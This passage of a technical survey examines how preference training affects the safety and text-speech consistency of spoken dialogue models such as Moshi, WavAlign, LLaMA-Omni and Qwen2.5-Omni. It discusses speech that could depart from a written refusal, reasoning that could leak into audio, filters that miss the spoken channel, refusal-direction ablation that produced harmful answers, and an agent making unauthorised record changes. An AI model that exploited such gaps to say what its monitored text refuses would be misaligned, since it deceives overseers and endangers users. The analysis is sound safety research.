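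Another test checked whether Moshi reproduced its training data. Given the first three seconds of the most common clip in its data, an early version of Moshi reproduced the rest at least 98% of the time. After Kyutai removed duplicates from the data, it found no copies in 100,000 attempts. An attempt to watermark the speech failed because passing the audio through Mimi again erased the watermark.

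### Preference training on real conversations

Kyutai later added preference training to Moshi. In an example from *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions* (Wu, Mazaré and colleagues, 2025), a user asks for the best way to break into a house. The original model offers tips, and the retrained one declines.

The data came from members of the public who talked to Moshi about whatever they liked. The researchers transcribed the conversations and discarded the users' audio for privacy. A language model, Mistral Large 2, then judged whether each of Moshi's replies was helpful, safe, accurate and well timed, among other criteria. Where the content was bad, Mistral wrote a better reply. Where Moshi had interrupted, the new reply began after the user had finished, and where Moshi had stayed silent, Mistral supplied an answer. A speech synthesiser then voiced the new replies and the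 users' side of the conversation.

Wu and colleagues used a version of DPO that adjusts for the length of the reply. They calculated it from the text tokens alone:

$$\pi^T(y\mid x)=\pi(T^y\mid x,\,A^y,\,A'^y)$$

T^y is Moshi's text in reply y, A^y its speech and A′^y the user's speech. The speech serves only as context. The researchers chose this after finding that training on both kinds of token was unstable. They compared four versions of the loss, and the table adds the model's scores before preference training:

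| Tokens in the loss | Question answering | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 36.1 | 70.9 |
| DPO on text | 39.2 | 77.8 |
| DPO on text and speech, one combined comparison | 35.5 | 69.7 |
| DPO on text and speech, separate comparisons | 35.3 | 69.9 |
| DPO on text, ordinary next-token training on speech | 34.3 | 78.3 |

Ranking the speech tokens eliminated the gains, probably because a synthesiser voiced many of the better replies, while the worse ones were Moshi's own recordings. The better replies had better words or timing, but they didn't necessarily sound better. DPO on speech tokens would also have taught Moshi to prefer any acoustic quirks of the synthesiser. This is a problem with these particular pairs, and pairs that differed only in how faithfully they voiced the text might work better.

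The safety score averages two tests, ALERT and XSTest. The ALERT score rose from 80.0 to 85.3. The score on XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that look unsafe, rose from 61.8 to 70.4, so the model didn't improve just by refusing everything. Results varied by subject, with scores rising by 24.3% on kidnapping and falling by 1% on illegal drugs.

Here the researchers transcribed the speech and scored the transcript, so the improvement they measured was in what users would hear. The two papers may have used different versions of Moshi and different graders, so the gap between 80.0 for speech and the earlier 83.05 for text doesn't show that Moshi is less safe aloud. A fair comparison would score the text and speech of the same replies.

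### Why pairs about timing improved safety

The pairs that improved safety most were nominally about timing:

| Difference within each pair | Pairs | Question answering | Safety | Words before a long pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 36.1 | 70.9 | 20.8 |
| Words only | 30,045 | 36.7 | 67.7 | 26.5 |
| Interrupting or waiting | 16,177 | 37.2 | 70.1 | 26.1 |
| Staying silent or answering | 72,223 | 39.4 | 77.2 | 88.5 |
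| Final mixture | 93,490 | 39.2 | 77.8 | 51.4 |

Pairs that differed only in their words made the model slightly less safe by this measure. Pairs in which Moshi had stayed silent produced nearly all of the gain. One explanation is that a silent model can't refuse, so teaching it to respond gives it more chances to refuse. These pairs may also have helped because they contain answers written by Mistral and so teach content as well as timing, or because there are more than twice as many of them as pairs about words. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

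A loss on text tokens can teach Moshi when to talk because the text stream includes padding, which Moshi produces instead of words when it waits. Training on silence pairs made the model talk too much, with about four times as many words before a 1.6-second pause. The final mixture has fewer of these pairs, and the researchers also made padding more likely when people tried the finished model.

Raters read transcripts of those conversations, so they couldn't judge the voice. They rated the retrained model as more engaging than the original. They also rated it more coherent and helpful in conversations of about 30 seconds, but the results were mixed in longer ones.

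In later work, Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve Moshi's handling of pauses, turns and interruptions. They added a reward for the quality of the reply, so that improving the timing wouldn't make the content worse. They also trained PersonaPlex, which *M3-DuplexBench* (2026) describes as a Moshi-based model whose voice and role developers can set with prompts.

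### Does the speech still match the text?

Text-only preference training changes Moshi much as retraining a Thinker while keeping its old Talker would. Moshi computes the probabilities of the text tokens from the context vector before the Depth Transformer runs, so a loss on those tokens sends no training signal to the Depth Transformer. Its weights stay essentially the same, but the context vectors it reads come from an altered network.

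Wu and colleagues checked for damage by comparing transcripts of the speech with the text stream, in two versions of Moshi with different voices:

| Model | WER before | WER after |
|---|---|---|
| Main voice | 5.70% | 4.89% |
| Alternative voice | 3.78% | 5.88% |

The main voice followed its text slightly better after training. The alternative voice made about two more errors per hundred words, even though its safety score rose from 66.2 to 77.2. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch in the data, because all the synthetic replies used the main voice. The Depth Transformer in the alternative version received context vectors shaped by this data.

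So training on text alone can make a model's replies safer while its speech matches them less closely. The changes are small and reported without margins of error, so some of the difference could be chance. The WER is also averaged over whole conversations, so it can't show whether the extra errors were more common in refusals.

### Reasoning in the text stream

Researchers have since used Moshi's inner monologue for text it isn't supposed to say aloud. In *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?*, Shih, Raj and colleagues (2025) trained Moshi to write a transcript of the user's question, then its reasoning, then its answer. The training data pairs the reasoning with silent speech tokens. This training made Moshi 2.4 times as accurate on average on a set of spoken reasoning tests. To save time, they also trained it to start reasoning before the user finished speaking.

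Starting to reason before the question ends leads to more mistakes, because the rest of the question may change the problem. In *RetroThinker*, Shih, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Moshi to check each step and correct its mistakes. In one problem, two girls each take a sixth of 24 litres of water and a boy takes 6 litres. Moshi writes that the girls took 4 litres between them, marks the step as wrong, corrects the figure to 8 and works out that 10 litres remain. Both versions stay in the text stream, because Moshi can't go back and delete the mistake after the audio has continued past that point.

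The training has three stages. Moshi first learns the format from artificial errors, then trains on its own errors with corrections from another language model. The last stage is DPO, which favours short reasoning with a correct answer. Like Kyutai, the researchers calculate the loss from the text stream alone.

They score accuracy from a transcript of the audio, since that is what the user hears. On spoken versions of GSM8K's school math problems, the best combination gained 11 percentage points over ordinary reasoning with almost the same delay. Moshi is still weak at this task, and the most accurate version got 35% right. The corrections are also often pointless. In one version, 42% of the revised steps were logically identical to the originals.

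The main change for safety is that the text stream now includes reasoning, so it no longer matches what Moshi is supposed to say. A tester has to remove the reasoning before comparing the text with the audio. Otherwise, the word error rate (WER) will be high even when the model works perfectly. Similarly, a filter that reads the whole stream may block a good refusal if Moshi reasons about a dangerous dose before refusing to give it.

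A filter that skips the reasoning would miss cases where the model speaks its reasoning aloud. In Mini-Omni-Reasoner, the Talker may receive only the reply, but Moshi's Depth Transformer receives every reasoning token just before it produces the sound for that step. It has learned to pronounce ordinary text, and only its training keeps it silent during reasoning. Accuracy scores might not reveal a failure, because a spoken reply that included "4 litres" from the reasoning and then ended with the right answer could still count as correct.

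## Step-Audio-AQAA and WavAlign: preference training on text tokens only

Like Kyutai, the Chinese company StepFun left speech tokens out of its preference loss, in June 2025 with Step-Audio-AQAA. Chen and colleagues developed a fuller method based on this idea, WavAlign, in April 2026. Both teams wanted to improve a model's words without making its voice worse. WavAlign's results suggest that leaving out speech tokens does protect the voice but does little to protect refusals.

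### Masking the speech tokens in DPO

Step-Audio-AQAA is a 130-billion-parameter language model that produces text and speech tokens in one sequence. It alternates ten text tokens with 15 speech tokens until the text runs out, then continues with speech tokens alone. As *STITCH* explains, designers of such interleaved models choose the ratio so that the text stays ahead of the speech. The seven tokens of "I can't help with that." fit in the first group of ten, so the model writes the whole refusal before it produces any speech tokens.

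Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Step-Audio-AQAA*, first applied DPO to every token and found that text and speech no longer matched in some replies. They suspected that DPO had damaged the model's ability to generate speech tokens, so they removed those tokens from the loss. In the DPO formula, this means replacing g(y) with a sum over the text tokens only:

$$g_T(y)=\sum_{t}\mathbb{1}[y_t\notin A]\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

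A is the set of speech tokens, and the indicator 𝟙 equals 1 for a text token and 0 for a speech token. The rest of the loss stays the same, and earlier speech tokens remain in the context y_{<t}.

Masking the speech tokens removes most of the terms in the DPO sum. Step-Audio-AQAA uses about 42 speech tokens a second, so an eight-second reply has more than 300 of them and perhaps 25 text tokens. Ordinary DPO would include all the speech tokens when comparing two replies, even if the only important difference was one wrong fact.

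There is little evidence that masking helped. Huang and colleagues don't report how often text and speech diverged, compare the masked loss with the ordinary one, or describe the preference pairs. Their final model is a weighted average of three versions of the network, and the DPO version has a weight of only one eleventh. Human testers compared that model with two competitors on nine abilities, which included role-playing and singing but not safety.

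Another experiment in the same paper shows how much this model's speech relies on its text. GPT-4o gave a version trained to produce only speech tokens 0.03 for factual accuracy, against 0.67 for the version with the ten-to-15 pattern. The speech-only version could apparently compose almost nothing useful, unlike the text-free version of Moshi, which answered about a fifth of one set of questions. Huang and colleagues conclude that the text has to cover the speech that follows it. But that can't fully explain the results, because a pattern of three text tokens to five speech tokens, nearly the same ratio, scored zero.

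StepFun has since applied preference training to speech tokens too. *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models that includes a speech synthesiser trained on human preferences about its audio and a conversational model trained with a reward model's scores. The report doesn't specify whether those scores affect the conversational model's speech tokens or only its text.

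### How WavAlign works

WavAlign combines reinforcement learning on the words with supervised training on both the words and the sound. For each prompt, the model produces four spoken replies, which the system converts to audio. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores the audio of each reply from 1 to 5, with a single score covering both content and delivery.

The reinforcement learning method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares each score with the average of the four. It makes the text of the better replies more likely and the text of the worse ones less likely, without ranking their speech tokens. Meanwhile, the supervised part trains the model to reproduce example replies, including their speech tokens, which keeps the voice from drifting. The total loss at step t is

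$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{supervised}}+\lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}^{\text{text}}$$

The weight λ_t changes during training. Chen and colleagues want it to be high only when at least one of the replies is acceptable and the scores differ enough to be informative. They first calculate

$$\lambda^{\text{raw}}_t=0.8\;\sigma\big(k\,(R_{\max}-3)\big)\;\frac{\operatorname{Var}(R)}{4}$$

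R is the set of four scores, R_max is the highest, and k controls how sharply the weight falls when even the best reply scores below 3. The largest possible variance on this scale is 4, so the last factor lies between 0 and 1. The supervised part always has at least a fifth of the total weight.

| Scores of the four replies | Variance | Raw weight on GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 2, 1 | 2.5 | At most 0.5 |
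| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 0.25 | Below 0.025 |

To prevent sudden jumps, each new weight is nine tenths of the previous weight plus one tenth of the raw value. In training, the weight started at about 0.1 to 0.2 and settled between 0.35 and 0.55.

Those final values are surprisingly high. Even 0.35 requires an average variance of at least 1.75 among replies to the same prompt. When people rated repeated replies from VITA-Audio, one of the two models in the study, the average variance was only 1.07 for content and 0.39 for sound. Gemini may spread its scores more widely than people do, or the replies may have become more varied during training. But erratic scoring would also raise the variance, and the formula would count those scoring errors as useful information.

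### Who gets the blame for a departure

The judge receives the audio, so it could detect speech that doesn't match a written refusal, but its score is used to train only the text tokens.

Suppose all four replies contain the text "I can't help with that", but in one of them the voice adds dangerous instructions. The judge gives the three good replies 5 and the bad one 1. The average is 4, so each good reply gets a bonus of 1 and the bad one gets a penalty of 3. (GRPO also rescales these values, but by the same factor for all four.) If the model wrote each refusal before it began to speak, the updates to the identical text tokens cancel out, and the model learns nothing from the spoken instructions that the judge penalized.

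If the four texts differ, the penalty falls on the words that accompanied the bad audio, which might be the best refusal of the four. The supervised part trains the speech tokens, but on example replies rather than the model's own mistakes, so it can't single out the bad audio.

WavAlign is therefore better suited to improving the model's text than to making the speech match that text. To improve the match, a developer could separately compare a transcript of the speech with the text and apply the resulting score to the speech tokens.

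### Text and speech gradients

Chen and colleagues give two main reasons for not applying preference training to speech tokens. One is based on gradients, which specify how training would change each weight. They computed one gradient from the loss on text tokens and another from the loss on speech tokens, then measured the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means that both losses would change the weights in the same direction, and −1 means opposite directions.

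The average was close to zero. If g_T and g_S are the two gradients, a small training step of size η on the text changes the speech loss by approximately

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_S\approx-\eta\,\lVert g_T\rVert\,\lVert g_S\rVert\cos(g_T,g_S)$$

With a cosine near zero, training on text should on average barely change how well the model predicts speech tokens. But individual values varied widely, so some steps could still help or harm the voice.

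Text gradients were also much stronger in preference training and dominated the updates to shared weights. The speech tokens received a weak and noisy signal, because every token in a reply shares the same overall score. If a judge marks a reply down for a wrong date, training on all tokens also makes its speech tokens less likely, even if the model pronounced everything well.

The gradients also provide no evidence that learning to write refusals makes the speech tokens more faithful to them. But Chen and colleagues measured the gradients across all their training data, and the result might be different for refusals.

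### Judges are less reliable on sound

The other reason is that automatic judges agree with people less about sound than about content. To test this, Chen and colleagues used 40 prompts for each of two models and generated about eight spoken replies per prompt. People rated the content from a transcript and the sound from the audio, and five AI judges rated both.

The most relevant measure is how closely a judge's ranking of replies to the same prompt matched the human raters' ranking, because GRPO works by comparing replies to the same prompt. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table gives the results for the judge that WavAlign uses and for the judge that agreed most with the raters.

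| Judge | Model judged | Agreement on content | Agreement on sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | VITA-Audio | 0.499 | 0.145 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Kimi-Audio | 0.583 | 0.289 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | VITA-Audio | 0.699 | 0.294 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Kimi-Audio | 0.700 | 0.505 |

All five judges did worse on sound than on content for both models. The gap is less consistent when all the replies are compared together. For Kimi-Audio, Gemini 3 Flash's scores then correlated with people's almost equally on sound and content (0.758 and 0.756), so it could evidently distinguish good audio from bad. Ranking several replies to one prompt is harder because they often sound much alike, and people probably disagree about them too.

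Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a better audio judge might change their conclusions. The low agreement is a reason to distrust this kind of reward for speech tokens today, but it doesn't show that preference training on speech can't work. Alibaba's DPO for the Talker in Qwen2.5-Omni avoided part of the problem by using word error rate, which doesn't require judging how a voice sounds.

### What the text-only restriction gained

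The cleanest comparison keeps the weights on reinforcement learning and supervised training equal and fixed, and changes only which tokens the preference loss covers. VITA-Audio scored 52.60 on reasoning and 2.60 out of 5 on expressiveness when the loss covered only text tokens. When it covered all tokens, the model scored 48.70 and 2.48, both below its scores before any of this training.

With text-only preferences, the changing weight raised the scores further, to 55.24 and 2.92, but with preferences on all tokens it barely helped (48.84 and 2.50). Without smoothing, the text-only version fell to 53.15 and 2.53.

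The next table compares the main training methods on VITA-Audio. The reasoning column averages four tests from VoiceBench, including one on following instructions. The last column gives the share of AdvBench's harmful requests that the model refused.

| Training | Reasoning | Expressiveness | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 51.9 | 2.55 | 94.1 |
| Supervised only | 50.0 | 2.59 | 99.2 |
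| DPO on all tokens | 48.3 | 1.22 | 65.0 |
| DPO on text tokens | 52.1 | 2.56 | 71.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on all tokens | 52.0 | 2.43 | 96.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on text tokens | 53.1 | 2.56 | 96.3 |
| Full WavAlign method | 55.2 | 2.91 | 97.1 |

DPO on all tokens more than halved the expressiveness score, and restricting it to text tokens prevented the drop. The restriction made a much smaller difference for reinforcement learning alone. These comparisons all come from VITA-Audio, because the Kimi-Audio tests did not include text-only versions of DPO or reinforcement learning alone.

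Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied both the training reward and the expressiveness scores, so WavAlign could have raised the scores without making the speech more expressive to human listeners. A blind listening test on 80 items reduces this concern. Listeners preferred the trained model on 68.8% of the items and the original on 17.5%, and they also found the trained model's speech more natural.

### Why text-only DPO lost refusals

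The refusal column follows a different pattern from the others. DPO on text tokens left reasoning and expressiveness almost unchanged, but the unsafe response rate rose from 5.9% to 28.7%. General damage to the model could explain the 35.0% rate after DPO on all tokens, but it can't easily explain the increase after DPO on text tokens alone.

A more likely cause is how Chen and colleagues chose the DPO pairs. For each prompt, they generated eight replies, scored each one for content and sound, and averaged the two scores. They used the highest-scoring reply as the better output and the lowest as the worse one if the two differed by at least half a point. The published instructions for judging content penalise evading the question and don't mention safety. The guide for human raters even lists refusing without a reason as an example of a very poor answer.

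A judge following those instructions could rank a harmful answer above a refusal. Suppose the refusal scores 2 for content and 4 for sound, while the harmful answer scores 4 for both. The averages are 3 and 4, so the pair qualifies, and DPO makes the harmful text more likely. The mask doesn't prevent this because the harmful content is in the text tokens, which DPO still trains on.

Averaging in the score for sound can also make a reply with worse words the preferred output because its voice is more pleasant. The text-only loss then rewards the worse words.

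Reinforcement learning used a similar judge without losing refusals. It makes smaller changes to the model, and if all four replies are similar refusals with the same score, it has nothing to reinforce. DPO's pairs come from the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight replies. This explanation is plausible, but Chen and colleagues don't report how many pairs ranked a harmful answer above a refusal. Only 74 of the 13,510 training prompts come from datasets explicitly about safety, so some of the loss of refusals may have come from pairs on ordinary subjects that taught the model to be more compliant in general.

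Supervised training alone produced the highest refusal rate, 99.2%, so the full method's small advantage over plain reinforcement learning (97.1% against 96.3%) may come from its supervised part. Kimi-Audio's refusal rate was 100% before training, 88.5% after DPO on all tokens, and 99.5% after the full method.

Kyutai's text-only DPO, whose judging criteria did include safety, made Moshi safer instead. A developer who masks the speech tokens therefore still has to check how the preference pairs affect the model's refusals.

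Although WavAlign uses a judge that listens during training, VoiceBench scores only written output, so all of the AdvBench figures describe the models' text.

### Shared weights and separate Talkers

Chen and colleagues list three designs, interleaved, parallel and thinker-talker, but tested only the first two. The design matters because it determines how many of the speech-producing weights a text-only loss can change.

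Long, Shen and colleagues (2025) built VITA-Audio to reduce the delay before the first sound. One language model produces both text and speech tokens, and ten small modules predict further speech tokens from its hidden states. The modules share the main model's embeddings and output layers, so training on text changes those parts as well as the hidden states that the modules read.

Kimi-Audio only partly separates text from audio. According to *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* (2025), its lower layers process both together, and the network then splits into a text branch and an audio branch, each with its own layers.

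| Design | Weights that a text-only loss can change | Speech weights that it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Step-Audio-AQAA | The whole language model | Only the module that makes the waveform |
| VITA-Audio | The main model, with its embeddings and output layers | The inner layers of the ten small modules |
| Kimi-Audio | The shared lower layers and the text branch | The audio branch |
| Thinker and separate Talker | The Thinker | The whole Talker |

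In the first three designs, masking the speech tokens stops the preference loss from ranking sounds but doesn't freeze the weights that generate speech. This is one reason WavAlign needs its supervised part. With a separate Talker, a developer can keep the speech-generating weights unchanged by training only the Thinker. The developer can also train the Talker on separate preference data, as Alibaba does in *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, without changing the Thinker's text.

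In *SpeechGym*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this division on Qwen3-Omni. They used reinforcement learning to improve its handling of customer-service calls, training a small set of added weights in the Thinker and leaving the Talker unchanged. The reward depended on whether the model used its tools successfully and completed the task, not on how it sounded. On τ-Voice, a separate test in which the model talks to a simulated customer, its success rate rose from 24% to 53%, and the share of tasks in which it made unauthorised changes to records fell from 23% to 10%.

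The simulated customer in τ-Voice receives the model's words from a speech recogniser that transcribes telephone-quality audio. The Talker, which wasn't retrained, therefore conveyed the retrained Thinker's words well enough for the customer to act on them. Fan and colleagues didn't compare the speech with the text or test refusals, so they could have missed rare cases where the speech differed from the text.

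Qwen3-Omni is an easier case than Qwen2.5-Omni, whose Talker reads the reply's hidden states. In *SHANKS*, Chiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) retrained only Qwen2.5-Omni's Thinker, to make it reason while the user is still speaking, and then passed its new hidden states to the old Talker. WavAlign's supervised training lets the speech-producing weights adjust as the text changes, which a frozen Talker can't do.

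## LLaMA-Omni and what hidden states carry beyond the text

If a developer retrains the Thinker and keeps the old speech decoder, the resulting speech depends on what the decoder takes from the Thinker's hidden states. This is hard to isolate in most designs because the decoder also receives the words. LLaMA-Omni's decoder receives only hidden states, so every word it speaks has to come from them (Fang, Guo et al., 2024).

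### A decoder that receives only hidden states

LLaMA-Omni adds speech to an existing text model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An encoder and a small adaptor convert the user's question into vectors that the language model can process. For the k-th text token of the reply, t_k, the speech decoder receives

$$h_k=f(X,t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})$$

where X is the request and f is the language model's computation. This is the hidden state from which the model chooses t_k, so it doesn't depend on which token the model chooses.

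The decoder makes 25 copies of each hidden state, passes them through two transformer layers, and predicts either a speech token or a blank for each copy. It then merges repeated tokens and deletes the blanks to get the final sequence. The training method, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), adds up the probabilities of all the arrangements that produce the recorded speech, so nobody has to mark where each word begins.

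In Fang and colleagues' tests, the language model always picks its most probable token. The hidden state determines that token, so the decoder can in principle work out every word. With random sampling, the hidden state no longer determines which token is chosen. Suppose the model gives "Sure" a probability of 55% and "I'm" 45%, and the system samples "I'm". The decoder might say "Sure", because the hidden state makes that word more probable. But CTC lets the decoder start a word late, so it could instead wait for the next hidden state, which reflects the sampled word. Any mismatch would probably last only a word or so, because every later hidden state follows from the written refusal.

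A similar problem could arise when an operator bans a word by setting its probability to zero. The ban applies after the network has computed the hidden state, so the word would be missing from the text but might still be in the decoder's speech.

The 25 copies also limit how much the decoder can add. "I can't help with that." has seven tokens, or eight with the end marker, which allows at most 200 speech tokens. That is roughly seven seconds of speech, since the training replies average about 29 speech tokens a second. A short refusal therefore can't lead into a minute of instructions. The loop in Qwen2.5-Omni's Talker has no such limit.

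Training has two stages:

| Stage | What Fang and colleagues train | What they freeze | What the loss covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adaptor and language model | Speech encoder | Text tokens |
| 2 | Speech decoder | Speech encoder, adaptor and language model | Speech tokens |

The language model is frozen in the second stage, so learning to speak can't change what it writes. The first stage can change its text, and seems to have damaged its refusals. The training data consists of 200,000 spoken exchanges adapted from general instruction datasets, with no mention of safety examples. Foo and Lee (2026) had to exclude LLaMA-Omni from their study of refusals, *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, because it refused almost nothing.

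Fang and colleagues transcribed replies to 199 spoken instructions to see how well the speech matched the text. They also had GPT-4o score the written and spoken versions from 1 to 5. Two of the systems they compared with LLaMA-Omni use Orca, a conventional speech synthesiser that receives only text.

| System | WER between speech and text | Drop in score from text to speech |
|---|---|---|
| SALMONN with Orca | 3.78% | 0.04 |
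| Qwen2-Audio with Orca | 6.77% | 0.09 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 10.82% | 0.52 |
| SpeechGPT | 45.00% | 0.79 |

Hidden states alone are enough to produce mostly intelligible speech, but about one word in nine is wrong. Fang and colleagues blame the small amount of training data, about 1,000 hours of speech. The missing text tokens may be another cause.

### Giving the decoder the text as well

The successor to LLaMA-Omni supplies both. Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLaMA-Omni 2* that hidden states provide context while the sampled tokens provide the precise words. Qwen2.5-Omni simply adds the two vectors, but LLaMA-Omni 2 learns how to weight them:

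$$g_k=\sigma\big(W[\,u_k;e_k\,]+b\big),\qquad z_k=g_k\odot u_k+(1-g_k)\odot e_k$$

Here u_k is the hidden state after a small network has resized it, e_k is the embedding of the token, and z_k is what the decoder receives. W and b are learned, σ maps each entry of the gate g_k to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The decoder receives mostly the token embedding where the gate is near 0 and mostly the hidden state where the gate is near 1. The balance can differ from token to token.

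The order of training should make the decoder rely more on the text than on the hidden states. The decoder first learns to generate speech from token embeddings alone. Fang and colleagues then add the hidden states and train the gate and the decoder, keeping the language model frozen.

OpenTrain AI's *LLaMA-Omni2* (2025), a summary of the paper's results, lists these error rates for the 7-billion-parameter version:

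| Version | WER between speech and text |
|---|---|
| Hidden states and text, with the gate | 3.26% |
| Without the gate | 4.89% |
| Without the text embeddings | 6.83% |

Removing the text roughly doubles the errors, so the decoder uses it. The version without the gate probably combines the two inputs more simply, perhaps by adding them as Qwen2.5-Omni does. If so, adding them is somewhat less accurate than gating.

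The table doesn't include a decoder that receives only text, so it can't show whether the hidden states make the speech more accurate or whether the text alone accounts for the accuracy. Training the decoder to read text aloud seems to matter more than either input. A decoder listed as "text pretrained", which presumably skipped that training, had an error rate of 10.34%.

LLaMA-Omni 2 also removes its predecessor's limit on speech length. After the decoder receives the last text token, it keeps producing speech tokens until it stops on its own. The decoder is also more capable than its predecessor's because it starts from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model about the size of all of Mini-Omni. This starting point may let it compose a little text of its own.

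Designers have other reasons to keep hidden states. Well before Qwen2.5-Omni, *Speak While You Think* (2023) proposed them as a substitute for the part of the sentence that isn't written yet. *SimulS2S-LLM* (2025), on simultaneous speech translation, reports that taking hidden states from several layers improved the spoken translation by about one point of ASR-BLEU, which measures how closely a transcript of the speech matches a reference translation. The last layer is mostly suited to choosing text tokens and has partly dropped information that the other layers contain. *VocalNet-MDM* (2026) credits Qwen3-Omni for its thinker-talker design, but its Talker still receives the Thinker's hidden states.

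### What VITA-Audio's decoder gets from one hidden state

VITA-Audio's ten small modules receive the language model's last hidden state and the embedding of the token it just predicted. Long and colleagues chose such small modules after an experiment on an earlier step, in which the main model produced the speech tokens itself.

One experiment used a Chinese sentence about a group of people travelling to Guizhou, which contains the character 行, pronounced *xing* or *hang* depending on the context. Just before the model pronounced the two-character word 一行, every text position except that word's was hidden. The model still correctly said *yixing*, so the word's hidden state must have carried enough information about the rest of the sentence to determine the pronunciation.

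When they hid all the text positions, the model produced babble, even though it could still use the speech it had already generated. This is mildly reassuring, because the speech lost its content instead of turning into some other fluent answer. But the sentence was harmless, and a model that babbles without text might behave differently when it receives a refusal along with hidden states that point to a different answer.

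Long and colleagues compare the modules with the full model as a source of speech, but they don't compare hidden states alone with text alone. Across three sets of questions, average accuracy fell from 45.6% in writing to 42.6% in speech when the main model produced every token, and from 44.0% to 40.0% when the modules produced the speech. The modules lose slightly more accuracy but still convey most answers.

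In VITA-Audio's fastest mode, the modules built to produce speech also write some of the text tokens, which means they can predict words that the main model hasn't written yet. Dialogue gets worse in this mode, so Long and colleagues recommend it only for transcribing speech and reading text aloud.

### Forecasts, harmfulness and refusal

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) examined what hidden states contain by trying to predict later tokens from a single hidden state of the text model GPT-J-6B. They left out the next token, which the hidden state is meant to predict, and looked at tokens two or more positions ahead. At some layers, they matched the model's own later predictions with over 48% accuracy.

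Speech models contain forecasts of this kind too. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) examines models that mix speech and text tokens. One of its methods applies the model's output matrix to hidden states from earlier layers to see which tokens they make most likely. In the model it describes in most detail, speech input looks like text from about layer 2 to layer 25, then like speech again in the last few layers. The researchers could recover the current word from these states more reliably than the next word or the final answer.

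These forecasts are mostly of what the model goes on to produce, so in a refusal they would mostly predict the rest of the refusal. That is much less worrying than hidden states carrying a suppressed answer, which neither study tested for.

The evidence on harmful requests is more direct. Zhao, Huang and colleagues show in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that text models represent whether a request is harmful and whether to refuse it along different directions in their hidden states. Pushing the hidden states along the harmfulness direction made a model treat harmless instructions as harmful. Pushing them along the refusal direction made it refuse, usually without changing whether it represented the request as harmful. Their summary of the work, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, adds that a model can internally represent a request as harmless and still refuse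 it.

Their text models therefore carry information that a written refusal doesn't show. The sentence "I can't help with that" is the same whether the model has classified the request as dangerous or refused a harmless one by mistake.

Much of this research concerns the prompt, but a speech decoder takes hidden states from the reply as input. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended the research to the reply in *HARC*. They found that hidden states can encode that content is harmful while the model is writing it, even when the model failed to recognise the request as harmful. They used this finding to train models to link harmfulness more tightly to refusal. For a voice model, it means the harmfulness signal is present at the positions the decoder uses.

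Foo and Lee studied the refusal direction in Qwen2.5-Omni, whose Talker does read hidden states. They used 588 harmful requests in synthetic speech, each paired with a harmless one on the same subject. Their measure is how strongly the Thinker leans towards refusing at its first token:

$$G=\log\frac{P(\text{refusal openers})}{P(\text{compliance openers})}$$

Refusal openers include "I'm" and "Sorry", and compliance openers include "Sure" and "Here". The average G for harmful requests was 6.85, so a refusal opener was typically about 940 times as likely as a compliance opener. The hidden state that determines the first word encodes the compliance alternative only very faintly.

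At each layer in turn, they found the direction that best separated harmful from harmless requests and removed it from the hidden states. The next table shows the effect on harmful requests from categories they hadn't used to find the direction.

| Where they removed the direction | Change in G |
|---|---|
| Output of the audio front end | −0.013 |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
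| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

At layer 26 of 28, the effect was still about half its maximum, so the refusal depends on this direction almost up to the layer that feeds the Talker. A direction found with typed requests worked almost as well on spoken ones, producing 99% of the effect at layer 16. This is consistent with the voice model inheriting its refusals from text training.

Removing the direction at layer 16 turned 75% of the Thinker's refusals into harmful answers, so the Thinker can still compose many of the answers it refuses to give. That ability is in its weights, and the experiment doesn't show that the hidden states contain a finished answer during an ordinary refusal. In another model, DeSTA2.5, a similar intervention produced no harmful answers.

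Some of the effect comes from the wording of the requests. The harmless ones followed templates, and when Foo and Lee replaced them with more natural questions, the change at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79. They therefore call the direction "refusal-linked" rather than a pure measure of harm.

### Would a decoder say any of this aloud?

The reason to worry is that hidden states carry information beyond the text, and a trained network can put it into words. LLaMA-Omni's decoder is such a network, since it turns hidden states into speech without receiving the text.

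The hidden states are not known to contain anything close to a harmful answer. A harmfulness signal can distinguish a burglar's question from a harmless one without containing instructions for getting through a locked door. The decoder would have to supply those details itself, and LLaMA-Omni's has only 425 million parameters and has never learned to answer questions. The concern becomes more serious with larger decoders, or if researchers find that refusals leave partial answers in the hidden states.

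The argument against worrying is that nothing in training teaches the decoder to say anything other than the text. It trains on speech that matches the text, and Qwen2.5-Omni also uses a reward based on word errors. During training, the language model processes a prepared reply instead of its own, so its hidden state sometimes favours one word when the prepared reply and the recording contain another. A decoder like LLaMA-Omni 2's, which also receives the actual token, then lowers its loss by following the token. This gives it some training in following the text when the two inputs disagree.

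Hidden states can also carry information that doesn't affect the output. At layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni, Foo and Lee could separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, yet removing the direction there barely changed G. A Talker might receive a clear sign that a request is harmful and still pronounce the refusal just as it would without that sign.

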